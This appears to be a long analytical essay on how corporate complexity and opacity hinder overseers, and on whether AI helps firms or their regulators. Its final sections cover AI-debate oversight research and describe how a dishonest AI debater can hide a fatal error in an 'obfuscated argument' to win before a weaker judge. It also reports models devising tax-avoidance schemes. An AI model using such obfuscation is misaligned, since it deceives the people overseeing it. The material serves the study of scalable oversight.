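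After the last round, the researchers asked participants what the average secret number had been for reports of different lengths. Their answers for the longest reports, with 16 to 20 numbers, were surprisingly pessimistic:

| Reports with 16 to 20 numbers | Average |
|---|---|
| Secret number | 3.6 |
| Receivers' guess during the game | 4.2 |
| Participants' estimate of the secret number afterwards | 2.5 |

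Most participants therefore knew that long reports tended to hide low numbers. Only 12.6% overestimated the average. But participants didn't use this knowledge enough during the game, and Jin and colleagues think overconfidence is partly why. About a third of the participants who took an addition test overestimated their scores. Someone who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 ought to suspect a mistake, because senders seldom hide a 7. An overconfident receiver trusts the sum and guesses 7. When Jin and colleagues simulated the game, they could reproduce the high guesses for middling numbers only by including overconfidence as well as naivety.

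Receivers learned the true number after every round and became somewhat more accurate, but senders with low numbers kept using complicated reports. In earlier experiments, where senders could refuse to report anything, repeated feedback taught receivers to assume the worst when a sender reported nothing. People may therefore be slower to distrust a complicated answer than a missing one. If so, a company may do better to bury a bad fact in a long report than to omit it, even apart from the legal risk of omission.

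The experiment offers unusually clear evidence of intent, because senders had no reason to complicate their reports except to influence the receiver. It is less clear how far the result applies to annual reports, because large investors can hire analysts and spend more than a minute reading, and Li found no sign that hard-to-read reports distort share prices. The result probably applies better to households reading a loan contract.

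### Hospital prices that search engines couldn't find

Some organisations disclose information clearly enough but make it hard to find. From January 2021, a federal rule required US hospitals to publish their list prices, their cash prices and the prices they had negotiated with each insurer, which they had long kept secret. They had to put these in a data file on a public website, "easily accessible and without barriers".

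For the Wall Street Journal article *Hospitals Hide Pricing Data From Search Results*, McGinty, Mathews and Evans (2021) wrote a program to check 3,190 of these web pages. On 164 pages, covering 307 hospitals, they found code instructing Google and other search engines not to list the page. Anyone with the link could still open the page, but finding the link could take several clicks. At UPMC, a group of 40 hospitals based in Pittsburgh, prices could be seven clicks from the home page.

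Several hospital groups said that they had left the code there by mistake, which is plausible because web developers often use such code while building a page and remove it when they finish. Others had used it on purpose. Penn Medicine, NYU Langone and Novant Health said they wanted patients to see more useful information first, and Universal Health Services wanted them to accept a disclaimer. These explanations may be sincere, but the code also made the files harder to find for employers and software companies, which wanted the raw data to compare hospitals.

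After the reporters contacted the owners, the code disappeared from pages covering 182 of the 307 hospitals. Its removal is consistent with an honest mistake, but also with hospitals wanting to hide their prices only as long as nobody noticed.

Many hospitals didn't need the code because they hadn't published the required prices at all. Researchers who checked 100 of the largest US hospitals found that 65 were clearly breaking the rule, according to the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF 2021). The maximum fine was $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, which is little for a large hospital that expects to lose bargaining power if rivals and insurers can see its prices.

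In April 2021, federal regulators said hospitals and insurers should not block price data from web searches (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS bans coding hospitals use to hide prices from web searches*). The Biden administration later proposed much higher fines for large hospitals that don't publish their prices (ABI, *U.S. Proposes Raising Penalty for Hospitals That Don't Publish Prices*).

The rules for the file have since become stricter. If a negotiated price is a percentage or a formula instead of a fixed sum, the hospital must now report the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of what the insurer actually allowed it to charge, along with the number of payments behind those figures. A senior official must also confirm that the file is accurate and complete. Enforcement of these requirements began on April 1, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Hospital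 Price Transparency*.

### Podiatrists who perform heart surgery

Health insurers have had to publish their negotiated prices since July 2022, and they have published far too many. In a fact sheet, CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the size of the price files as one of three main barriers to using them. Most of the excess is what the industry calls "ghost rates", which are prices for services that a provider would never perform, such as heart surgery by a podiatrist. Ghost rates exist because a contract between an insurer and a group of doctors often sets a price for every service and applies those prices to every doctor in the group.

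Insurers also had to publish a separate file for each plan, even if many plans used the same doctors at the same prices. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 doctors and a contract that prices 5,000 services. A file listing every combination has 50 million rows. If each doctor provides only 100 of the services, 1 million of those rows are useful. If 20 plans share the same doctors, the insurer publishes 1 billion rows, or 1,000 for every useful price. Insurers had to publish these files every month until the rules changed in 2026, and some users told CMS that they couldn't download and process them fast enough to keep up.

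The government designed most of the system that makes insurers' prices so hard to find. The rule required insurers to supply every negotiated price in every plan, and they did. Some insurers may have been happy with the result, but following the rule was enough to produce it.

CMS found that many of the files on out-of-network care, which insurers pay for without a negotiated price, were nearly or completely empty. One likely reason is that insurers had to report a price only if they had at least 20 claims for it. The problem with these files is opacity rather than complexity, so better software would help only with the first set.

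In December 2025, CMS proposed that insurers leave out the ghost rates and publish one file per network of doctors instead of one per plan. It also proposed a file listing what had changed since the last update, so users wouldn't have to reprocess everything. For out-of-network care, it proposed lowering the threshold to 11 claims and counting claims over a longer period.

The government issued the final rule on October 5, 2026. It cuts ghost rates, expands the out-of-network data and makes executives vouch for the files' accuracy, according to *CMS finalizes price transparency overhaul for payers* (Emerson, 2026). Insurers will update the files every quarter instead of every month. *Trump administration revamps insurer price transparency reporting* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that employers welcomed the changes, while insurers had a more mixed response. *CMS Moves TIC Reporting to Quarterly,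 Sets Drug File Timeline* (McCrear, 2026) quotes a researcher who warns that missing inpatient prices, as well as ghost rates, make the files less useful.

### Writing for machine readers

The hospitals' blocking code left the price list visible to people who opened the page but instructed search engines to ignore it. CMS's 2025 proposal aimed to prevent this by requiring insurers to put a small text file in a standard place on their websites that shows software where to find the prices.

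Companies can also adapt their wording to a program that scores it. Loughran and McDonald note that the SEC has considered using the Fog index to help identify badly written documents. Suppose a report averages 30 words per sentence and 20% of its words are long, which gives it a Fog score of 20. If the company splits every sentence in two, the score falls to 14. The report moves from "unreadable" to the edge of "ideal", even if its explanations are no clearer.

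Something similar may have happened without any automatic scoring. In 1998, the SEC adopted rules requiring plain English in prospectuses, the documents companies publish when they sell securities. Li found that the typical annual report became less foggy soon after 1999, perhaps because companies used the same style in it. But reports kept getting longer, and after 2002 they became foggier than before the rules.

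A company that expects investors to rely on AI summaries has a reason to write for the summariser too. It could repeat the favourable facts and mention an unfavourable one only once, in a note many pages away. A Fog score wouldn't reveal this, because the index measures words and sentences, not where a fact appears. A better test would run the same summariser on reports the company wrote before and after learning that investors use it, and compare the results.

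## Does AI make complexity cheap to produce?

A company that writes documents for AI summarisers can also use AI to write them. AI has made long, professional-looking documents almost free to produce. It hasn't yet made elaborate legal and financial structures that cheap, because someone still has to check that a structure works and persuade other parties to join it. A product with a hidden weakness, such as a rigged pool of loans, can be cheap to build even without AI, since the seller mainly needs to know something that buyers don't.

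### Letters of 4,000 pages

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or a reputable outside source linked AI to a surge in requests to public bodies. In 87% of the cases, AI helped people write text with little effort, and they almost always did the rest of the process by hand. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

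Caseloads rose by 55% in 2025 at some German social courts, which rule on benefits disputes, and the courts attributed the increase largely to AI. Some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A clerk who spent two minutes on each page would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues searched for surges that someone had blamed on AI, so their collection can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed. In some of the services, requests began to rise before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers describe the strain so far as moderate, and simple countermeasures seem to have worked. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation.

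AI also affects bodies that handle complaints about companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has asked people to keep their complaints short after a surge in AI-compiled submissions (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission*). Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, although housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights also contributed to the rise (Loc, 2026, *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*). A senior Labour Party caseworker told The Guardian that AI had helped to write half of the emails her team receives (Kommersant, 2026).

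*The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026) describes complaints far more complex than their evidence justifies. Assuming eight-hour days, the title implies that investigating a complaint takes 480 times as long as writing it. This ratio comes from a slogan rather than a measurement, and Buck runs a financial firm, which has its own reasons to dislike complaints.

AI also makes it harder to spot a weak document by its appearance. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written by someone who worked at a Minneapolis firm that defends clients against lawsuits, describes filings that looked increasingly professional but remained legally unsound. Readers could once reject some weak documents at a glance. If weak and strong documents look alike, readers have to get much further into each one to tell them apart, which takes more work even if the documents are no longer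 than before.

### More paper in federal courts

The most detailed figures come from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and 46 million docket entries. (A docket entry records a step in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order.)

| | Before AI | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
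| Share of cases that are self-represented | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (second quarter of 2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (second quarter of 2025) |

By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court. Entries per case had risen by 38%, so the number of cases per court must have risen by roughly 87%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 41,490 self-represented lawsuits in 2025, compared with an average of about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers also rose, from 11.3% to 16.9%.

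The extra documents haven't made cases take longer. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases from 2023 to 2025 were about as likely to finish within 180 days as those from 2015 to 2019. Outcomes barely changed either. Judges dismissed about 60% of resolved cases before AI and 63% afterwards, and self-represented litigants still won less than 1% of the time. So courts have absorbed the extra work, but the figures don't show whether staff worked longer hours or read each document less carefully.

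Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes how much of the increase in filings is due to AI. It argues that rising household debt pushed more people into court without a lawyer, and that cuts to federal enforcement in 2025 left people to bring their own cases. It also notes that filings began to rise in 2021, two years before AI tools were in wide use. These are reasonable objections to attributing the whole increase to AI, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown cause and effect. But debt and weak enforcement don't easily explain why each case now generates more paperwork, including cases with lawyers.

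The two sides also disagree about software that detects AI-written text. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. The Georgetown article warns that such detectors often make mistakes. The results for 2019 to 2022 partly answer this objection, because a detector that routinely mistook legal prose for AI writing would have flagged more of those complaints.

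AI use in court filings is still hard to measure precisely. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors with filings that must have involved AI because judges had found invented cases cited in them. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar result in San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

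### Do companies gain from this?

Schmitz and colleagues found that most of this text comes from ordinary individuals acting in good faith, with a few organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations. This is good evidence that text now takes far less effort to produce, but it doesn't show that companies are using AI to confuse their overseers. The nearest evidence about companies is that cases with lawyers also produce more paperwork, and that some corporate debt collectors use AI to file lawsuits in bulk, according to studies that Georgetown Law cites.

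A company can benefit from an increase in AI-written complaints without submitting any itself. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 hours and spends 200 of them on complaints, which leaves enough time for eight complicated investigations of 100 hours each. If AI-written complaints double the time spent on complaints, the regulator can manage only six investigations, and some of the complaints may be about the companies that escape investigation.

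### Searching the law for tax schemes

Elaborate structures cost more to produce than text because they have to work. If a paragraph in a long letter is wrong, the reader still has to read it, but a mistake in a tax scheme can cost the company the whole tax saving.

Researchers were using computers to look for tax schemes long before chatbots. In 2015 and 2016, Erik Hemberg and colleagues published an evolutionary search, which generates many candidates, keeps the most successful and varies them to produce the next generation. They simulated tax evasion and audit policies together, with each adapting to the other. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, instead let simulated taxpayers explore a formal model of the law and treated unusually profitable sequences of actions as possible schemes. Both methods require translating the law into computer code,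 which may always be too laborious to do for a whole tax code.

Language models can read the law as written, but early ones made basic mistakes. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) discusses a tax calculation that GPT-4 got wrong. It also describes plans for "Shelter Check", an AI system that would find tax schemes before accountants and lawyers did, so that the authorities could shut them down.

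In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether AI models could devise tax schemes. They assembled 36 real US schemes, mostly from a public list kept by the IRS, and gave two models from 2024 the relevant extracts from the law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal of each scheme, but not the scheme itself. A tax expert graded the models' proposals from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 proposals that earned full marks for being legally and commercially workable, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, since the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions, IRS documents or elsewhere.

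The test was easier than searching the tax code unaided, because the researchers had already picked out the useful passages from hundreds of thousands of pages of law. The result still shows that a model could invent a workable scheme. Current models are much stronger than those from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### Good enough to avoid a penalty

A tax scheme can benefit a taxpayer even if it would lose in court. Under US law, a company that discloses a scheme can often avoid penalties if the scheme has a "reasonable basis", a much lower standard than being correct. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many schemes meet this standard but would fail in court, and that the taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited. For these taxpayers, complexity is worth paying for because it makes an audit less likely.

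The models distinguished between schemes that were potentially viable and schemes that were correct. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 about the 36 real schemes without an expert's analysis, it accepted 35 as potentially viable but only 26 as correct.

However, models from 2025 too often approved bad schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme would certainly fail. Three leading models still rated between 12 and 20 of the altered schemes as viable. They were also poor at grading other models' proposals. A company that relied on them might have filed schemes without even a reasonable basis, so it still needed an expert to check the results.

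That checking accounts for most of the cost. Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Since o1-preview succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, a lawyer would have to check a little over three proposals on average to find one that worked. If each took five hours, the search would cost about $16,000. If models could reliably detect their own errors, the cost would fall much further.

### What the advisers' fees paid for

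Enron agreed to pay its outside advisers and banks an average of $7.3 million for each of its 12 large tax deals. AI couldn't have replaced everything this money bought, because some banks invested in the deals and law firms put their names to the opinions that Enron needed for its accounts. If design and drafting made up half of the cost, and AI had done both for free, the average would still have been about $3.7 million per deal.

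Cheaper design would also have made little difference to Enron, which expected to save more than 20 times what it paid. It matters more for smaller companies that couldn't previously afford such schemes. If AI cut the cost of a simpler scheme to $50,000, a company that expected to save $200,000 would then have a reason to use it.

Smaller schemes are also less worthwhile to audit. An audit that takes 345 hours, the IRS average for large partnerships, costs $34,500 at $100 an hour. If it has a 10% chance of recovering $200,000, its expected return is only $20,000, so the overseer would not audit the company. If many smaller companies used such schemes, the total loss could be large even though no single case justified an audit. This is a projection, and none of the studies of AI and tax measured whether companies have begun to do this.

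### Keeping track of one's own structure

Complexity has traditionally carried risks for the firm that creates it. Enron had missing records, and SPV obligations surprised some senior bankers in 2007. A firm that loses track of its structure may miss a payment, breach a loan agreement or guarantee the same debt twice. These risks gave firms a reason to stop adding complexity even when their overseers were already confused.

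AI could remove much of that restraint. A system with access to every contract could keep a current map of who owes what to whom and warn managers before a new deal conflicted with an old one. The firm could then understand a structure that outsiders could not. The models that approved failing tax schemes in 2025 weren't reliable enough for this, but the task is easier than inventing schemes because the firm already has all the documents. The map would also be useful evidence for any overseer with the power to demand it.

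### Flaws planted in plain sight

A structure with a hidden weakness has to look sound and fail in a way that benefits its maker. The law can also contain hidden weaknesses by accident. Since 1901, Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from sitting in parliament, but many politicians didn't realise that another country's law had made them citizens. When this came to light in 2017, the deputy prime minister had to resign and the government nearly lost its majority. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses this example to illustrate a flaw that does damage as soon as someone discovers it, without a court case.

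To test whether AI could find such flaws, lawyers planted them in real legislation, taking between three and ten hours to create each one. One flaw used slightly narrower definitions that still matched the ordinary meanings of the words but legalized conduct most readers would expect the law to ban. Of six leading models from 2025, the best found 10% of the flaws and the others found between 2% and 7%, but the margins of error were too wide to rank them.

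Sadler and Sherburn expected expert lawyers to do much better, but they report no human score. The lawyers had shortened the legislation to make the task manageable, so finding a flaw in a full statute could be harder. The results suggest that in 2025 one person working for a day or so could plant a flaw that leading AI models would usually miss.

The same trick could work in a long contract, but nobody in this study asked AI to plant the flaws, so the study doesn't show how much labour AI would save. Labour was never the main obstacle anyway, since a bank that knows which loans are bad can rig its pools with ordinary software. AI might make more difference by hiding one harmful clause among hundreds of harmless ones, each with a plausible purpose.

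### Loopholes at machine speed

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) predicts that AI systems will find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems with unprecedented speed, scale and scope. He calls such an exploit a hack, meaning something that a system's rules allow but that defeats their purpose. This is much the same idea as creative compliance.

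In *the age of ai hacking is closer than you think*, an essay reproduced by The Broodle, Schneier argues that no government could rule quickly on hundreds or thousands of new tax loopholes, and that banks, hedge funds and consultants will be the first to build AI that looks for them. A loophole that nobody closes may also become permanent. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, he observes that many tax loopholes slowly become normal practice and lobbying sometimes gets them approved after the fact.

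The scheme that o1-preview invented supports the claim that AI can find loopholes, but not yet the claim that it can find them quickly. Only one of 72 attempts produced an apparently new scheme, which is far short of thousands, and an expert had to grade each attempt. If AI did find 1,000 loopholes and Congress closed 20 a year, closing them all would take 50 years, unless a single broad rule closed many at once.

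Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, could presumably remove the need for human checking. AI has already proved mathematical results that experts had failed to prove for decades. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a tax scheme's success may depend on how a judge interprets a vague phrase in a future case. Even superintelligent AI could only forecast that ruling. It could choose schemes that are likely to succeed, and a firm that expected no audit might not care about the remaining risk.

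### What AI can't sign

Most structures have no legal effect until other people act, however little they cost to design. A registrar has to record the company, a bank has to open its account, and a lender has to provide the money. These requirements vary greatly in how much they limit complexity.

Registration does little to limit the number of companies a group creates if it involves only a fee. If each company cost $500 a year to maintain, a group with 3,500 of them, like Enron's, would pay $1.75 million a year, far less than it might save in tax. A registrar that had to identify each company's owners, or decide whether to grant it a licence, would slow the process much more.

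The $405 filing fee hasn't kept people out of federal court either. The expertise a case requires seems to matter more. Shah and Levy found that self-representation hardly increased in complex types of case, such as patent and securities disputes. Patent work can require admission to a separate bar. But the pattern may partly reflect wealth, because people in these disputes can usually afford lawyers, as Georgetown Law points out.

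Judges are losing patience with the volume of AI filings. Susan Griffin, a British Columbia appeal judge, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to them (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

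Personal liability deters lawyers, but it mostly punishes errors. By April 2026, a researcher had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide of courts penalising people for AI-generated mistakes, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court ordered one Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. A court can quickly confirm that a cited case doesn't exist, but a 300-page filing with accurate citations may break no rule. As AI makes fewer mistakes, fewer of its users will face penalties, even if their documents are just as hard to read.

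Lenders and business partners may join a structure they can't follow, even though their own money is at stake. Investors in complex mortgage securities, for example, didn't demand extra interest for the added risk. A corporate group can also add complexity without any outsider's agreement, by having its subsidiaries lend to one another and guarantee one another's debts. AI could quickly multiply these contracts.

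Rules that require a genuine outsider are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Enron couldn't find an independent investor to put up even 3% of the money for Chewco. AI could have written Chewco's contracts in minutes, but Enron would still have needed an outsider willing to risk the money.

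## Will understanding stay expensive if overseers have AI too?

Overseers can use AI to read the documents that firms produce with AI. How much this helps depends on why a document or structure is hard to understand. A long contract takes time to read, and AI can save most of that time. But AI can't read a contract that the firm has withheld or settle a dispute about what a law is for.

### Long documents

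AI helps overseers most when the only difficulty is a document's length. A clerk would need 133 hours to read a 4,000-page letter to a German court, which would cost about $5,300 at $40 an hour. If an AI system could read a page for one cent, reading the same letter would cost $40.

AI saves an overseer less time when reading is only part of the job. Suppose an investigation takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent reading. If AI cut the reading time to zero, the overseer could complete five investigations in the time that one used to take. If reading took up only 20 of the 100 hours, the overseer could complete five in the time that four used to take.

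There is less good evidence than one might expect on how well AI reads company reports. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew their 2023 paper, *Bloated Disclosures*, in October 2025 after one of them could not replicate its key results, so its figures don't show what AI summaries can do. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were much shorter than the originals and better at explaining how the stock market reacted. It had also proposed a measure of "bloat" and linked bloated disclosures to less efficient share prices.

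*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) tests summaries by their effect on a judgement. An AI model reads either a company's disclosure or a summary of it, then uses only that text to estimate the chances that the company's shares will lose more than 5% in the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between. If the model put the chance of a large loss at 50% after reading the disclosure but 20% after reading the summary, the summary would have left out or played down something important, even if every sentence in it were true.

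An overseer could run this test on its own summariser before relying on it. However, if the model also misses a buried fact when it reads the full disclosure, the two estimates will agree and the test will not detect the omission.

Summaries can also help a reader decide what to ask. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* uses a complete record of investors' questions and the answers to study how AI summaries of annual reports affect communication between investors and managers. Knowing what to ask matters even more for an overseer, which can often compel the firm to answer.

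An overseer can also ask the AI for something specific instead of a summary, such as a list of every guarantee in a set of contracts, with page numbers. An examiner can check each entry in a minute or so, so false alarms take little time to dismiss. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no entry to check. An overseer can estimate how many there are by planting known examples, as Sadler and Sherburn did with flaws in legislation. If an overseer adds 50 guarantees to a set of test contracts and the AI finds 45 of them, it probably misses about 10% of guarantees like those. It may miss far more of the guarantees that a firm has deliberately disguised.

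### What AI has changed at the IRS

The US tax authority, the IRS, already uses AI widely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research and development. According to TIGTA (2025), the Treasury reported in August 2022 that the IRS was using AI to help choose which returns to audit.

The AI screening of large partnerships shows how little of the work the software has taken over. TIGTA's 2026 audit gives the number of returns left at each stage:

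| Stage | Partnership returns |
|---|---|
| The AI model analyses returns for 2021 | 282,884 |
| The model identifies some of the largest for consideration | 1,617 |
| Staff choose a sample from different industries | 150 |
| Staff select returns to audit | 78 |
| Staff add partnerships involved in related transactions | 82 |

The IRS ran the model only once, partly because the employees who reviewed the returns it flagged had limited time. They had 90 days to assess the risks in each return, and the IRS doesn't normally open an audit with less than 12 months left on the legal time limit. Running the model again would have flagged more returns for the same employees to review.

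It is too early to tell whether the model is good at selecting audits. Of the 82 audits, 33 have already closed without a change, so the final no-change rate will be at least 40%. That rate was 47% for all partnership audits of 2021 returns and almost 81% in GAO's earlier study of large partnerships, which is probably the closer comparison.

Specialists told the model which kinds of transaction to treat as risky, so it may miss a new kind of scheme. A firm that learned which kinds they had chosen could also design its transactions to avoid detection.

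The IRS may also struggle to improve its tools. GAO found that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI, and with no plan for finding the skills it needed. The agency's list of its AI uses was also incomplete.

### Claims that a computer can check

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, as with factoring a large number and sometimes with mathematical proofs. If the author writes a proof in a formal language, a program such as Lean can confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones. The check is mechanical, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author or even follow the argument. Such programs checked some of the mathematical results that AI systems proved in 2026.

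This approach would work for parts of finance. Formulas determine the payments on a structured product and how cash is divided among the holders of a mortgage security. A bank could supply a proof that the safest claim pays in full unless more than 30% of the loans default. An overseer could check the proof in moments, however convoluted the payment rules were.

The proof wouldn't establish how many loans will default, because that depends on the borrowers. It would also depend on its definitions. If Lehman's Repo 105 deals met the accounting definition of a sale, Lehman could have given its auditor a valid proof that its net leverage was 12.1. Someone would still have had to notice that the definition left out about $50 billion that Lehman had to pay back within days. A firm that wanted to mislead an overseer would focus on the definitions.

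Law is harder to formalise. Rates, deadlines and thresholds are easy to translate into code, but terms like "business purpose" and "reasonable basis" aren't. A typical tax return is probably mostly arithmetic, so a computer could check a large share of it. The computer would settle a much smaller share of disputes, because companies and tax authorities seldom disagree about arithmetic. The tax treatment of Enron's deals depended on whether they had a real business purpose, and Meta's accounting for its Louisiana campus depends on which activities matter most to the venture's performance.

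### Patterns too well hidden to find

Better AI doesn't help an overseer if finding the flaw would take too long on any computer, as may be true of a bank's rigged loan pools. Suppose the search time doubles each time the bank makes the problem one unit larger. In the same time, a computer a million times faster can then handle a problem only about 20 units larger, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. The bank can cancel out that gain by adding another 20 units.

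But the bank knows which loans it expected to fail, so an overseer that can demand its loan records and emails may not need to solve the puzzle.

### Evidence that the overseer can't see

AI can sometimes infer a missing fact from other sources, but often an overseer can get it only by being given access. In a recent case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

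According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So outsiders know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

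A second opinion would have been useful here. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much readers can lose when a company publishes only part of what it knows. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with both 1.3 and 1.97, so outsiders could not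 tell from it which was closer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A committee of the British Parliament has tried to get the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on November 27, 2026, and Pip White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter with the same title, asking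 for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason to keep information from the public isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that can read it in private.

Byrne's argument is strong, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Anthropic's explanation is also plausible, since details of how it speeds up research would be valuable to competitors. The company openly said that it had withheld evidence, so this is opacity and not deliberate complexity. The case shows most clearly that METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

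### Disputes about what a rule means

Sometimes an overseer has and understands every document, but the answer still depends on a contested judgement, such as whether Meta controls its Louisiana campus.

AI can make such a dispute cheaper to prepare by finding earlier rulings, setting out the arguments on each side and predicting what a court will decide. If it predicts an 80% chance that the tax authority will win, the authority has a better idea of whether to sue. But the prediction doesn't bind the court, and it may be wrong about a structure unlike any a court has considered.

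No program can verify what a law's purpose requires in a particular case, because lawmakers may have had several purposes or never considered such a case. Someone with legal authority has to decide, and AI may make that decision harder by giving both regulators and the firms they oversee better arguments.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers have studied the related problem of how a person can judge claims made by an AI that knows far more than they do. A 2018 proposal would have two AIs debate in front of a human judge. It is mainly meant to train AI systems, with the judge's decision as the reward. Each debater gains when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

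A debate between two AIs can reduce a huge question to a small one. Suppose a company claims that the guarantees in its 10,000 contracts add up to less than $1 billion. The first AI defends the claim by dividing the contracts into two halves and giving a total for each. The second AI, which has also read the contracts, says which total is wrong. The first AI divides that half in two, and they continue. After at most 14 rounds they are arguing about one contract, and the judge only has to read that one.

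This works because the second AI can always tell which half contains the mistake. The original theory guaranteed this by assuming both debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution for it.

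In an example from factoring, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it exactly. The debater actually made it by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater splits all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

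The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If only one is false, a random choice has a 10% chance of being right. If the dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, the chance of guessing right twice is 1%. The judge will usually end up with a small range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater will win.

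A company could defend a valuation in the same way. Its argument might have 1,000 steps, each plausible by itself, and lead to a result any expert would consider too good to be true. An auditor who had to find the faulty step might never succeed.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

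1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims to pursue. At the next step, it says whether the estimator's probability for that claim is too high, too low or about right.
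5. The prover divides that claim in turn, and so on until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. In the last round, the human judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is any inconsistency between the estimator's probabilities for a claim and for its parts.

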